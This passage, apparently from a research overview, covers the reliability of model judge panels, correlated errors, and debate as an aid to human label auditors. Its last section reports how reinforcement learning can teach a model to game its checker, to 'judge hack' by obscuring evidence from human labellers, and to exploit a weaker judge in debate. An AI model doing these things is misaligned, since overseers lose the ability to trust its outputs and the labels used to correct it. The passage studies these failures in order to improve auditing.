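Among models from different developers, similarity rose with capability. The team also found that judge models gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

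*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

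A standard formula converts a panel of n judges, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to panels that chose the better of two chatbot replies. All the panels judged the same 400 pairs:

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the vote |
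|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five older open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five open models and six leading ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading judges came from different companies but were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs, independent errors would overlap on 0.64% of pairs. At 7.7 times that rate, they overlap on about 5%, so when one judge is wrong, the other usually is too. The mixed panel's errors were more independent, but its vote was slightly less accurate because weak judges add new mistakes as well as new information.

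Labels can be unreliable even when every model judge agrees on them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Together, their votes were about as informative as those of two independent judges. When all nine agreed, their answer matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have matched it 99.99% of the time. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the mismatches may be reasonable readings.

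Results in mathematics are more encouraging. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different families solve each problem independently, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 attempts by one of them. This picked a correct answer on 56.7% of AIME 2024 problems, the highest score possible with those attempts, compared with 36.7% for a vote among the 12. On GPQA, the graduate science test, the advantage was only 2.6 points and could have been due to chance.

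Wrong answers to competition problems tend to scatter, so several models seldom agree on one. Liu estimates the chance that all M models give the same wrong answer as

s^M · Π [ ((1 − a)·k + j) / (k + j) ], for j = 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1

where a is the models' average accuracy, ρ is again the correlation between their errors, and s is the chance that a model which errs gives the most attractive wrong answer. For three models with a = 70% and s = 50%, the result is 0.3% if their errors are independent and 1.9% if ρ is 0.5. If s is 87%, as high as the agreement on Colombian law, it rises to 9.8%. The measured share was zero on AIME and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

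A developer could use the formula to tell when not to trust a unanimous panel, but measuring a, ρ and s requires gold answers, so human checks remain necessary. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the gold data required by more than half. In the audit above, such a judge could reduce the 600 human checks to 300 at best.

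### Helping people to check

If people can't judge the sampled items on their own, AI assistance might help. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critics also reported problems that weren't there. An auditor who believed these false reports would reject more correct labels.

In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who had no expertise in the ten scientific and technological subjects debated, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single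 model argued for one of the answers, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Debate clearly helped, partly by correcting false beliefs that the researchers had led about half the participants to hold at the start. But an auditor who is right 57.6% of the time is not much use, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. If such auditors were equally accurate on right and wrong labels, they would report an error rate of 43.9% when the true rate was 10%, and 45.4% when it was 20%. With 600 labels, the margin of error would be larger than this 1.5-point difference. A weighted vote among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

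Results with other subjects and judges vary. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who read debates about COVID-19 claims were right 70.1% of the time, and models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5%. Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%.

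People who audit training labels usually know which answer the model gave, and may assume it is right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with GPT-4 in *Confirmation bias*, telling participants that the model was usually but not always correct. Reading arguments for both answers helped participants when the model was wrong, but did not help overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

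Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people alone. Part of that success on factual questions could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model otherwise. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it will help less as models improve.

### Honest errors and outputs shaped to please

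Some labelling errors, such as misreading a minus sign, have nothing to do with the model being trained, but reinforcement learning can also make the model produce more of the bad solutions that a labeller wrongly accepts, because it favours whatever the labeller accepts. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 2% of bad solutions, and the ones it accepts all end with a confident summary. An audit before training would find this 2% error rate. Training then makes confident summaries more common, so the checker may end up accepting most of the bad solutions even though it hasn't changed. The trained verifiers described earlier failed in a similar way when models learned to append problems they had already solved.

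Training could also exploit weaknesses in human judgment, a failure that Carro and colleagues call *judge hacking*. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which people questioned an adviser who had been told which answer to defend. Many of the questioners' mistakes came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. A model rewarded for persuading its labellers could learn to obscure evidence too.

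A model can also improve at a task while learning to exploit its judge. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which debate training with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy in mathematics while the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

One audit before training is therefore not enough. Developers would need to repeat it on new outputs, using checkers whose verdicts never serve as rewards, and track whether the labeller is accepting a larger share of bad solutions. If the outputs have become convincing enough to mislead these checkers too, the measured error rate will stay low. Step labels are also limited because they judge only the written reasoning, which may not be how the model reached its answer.
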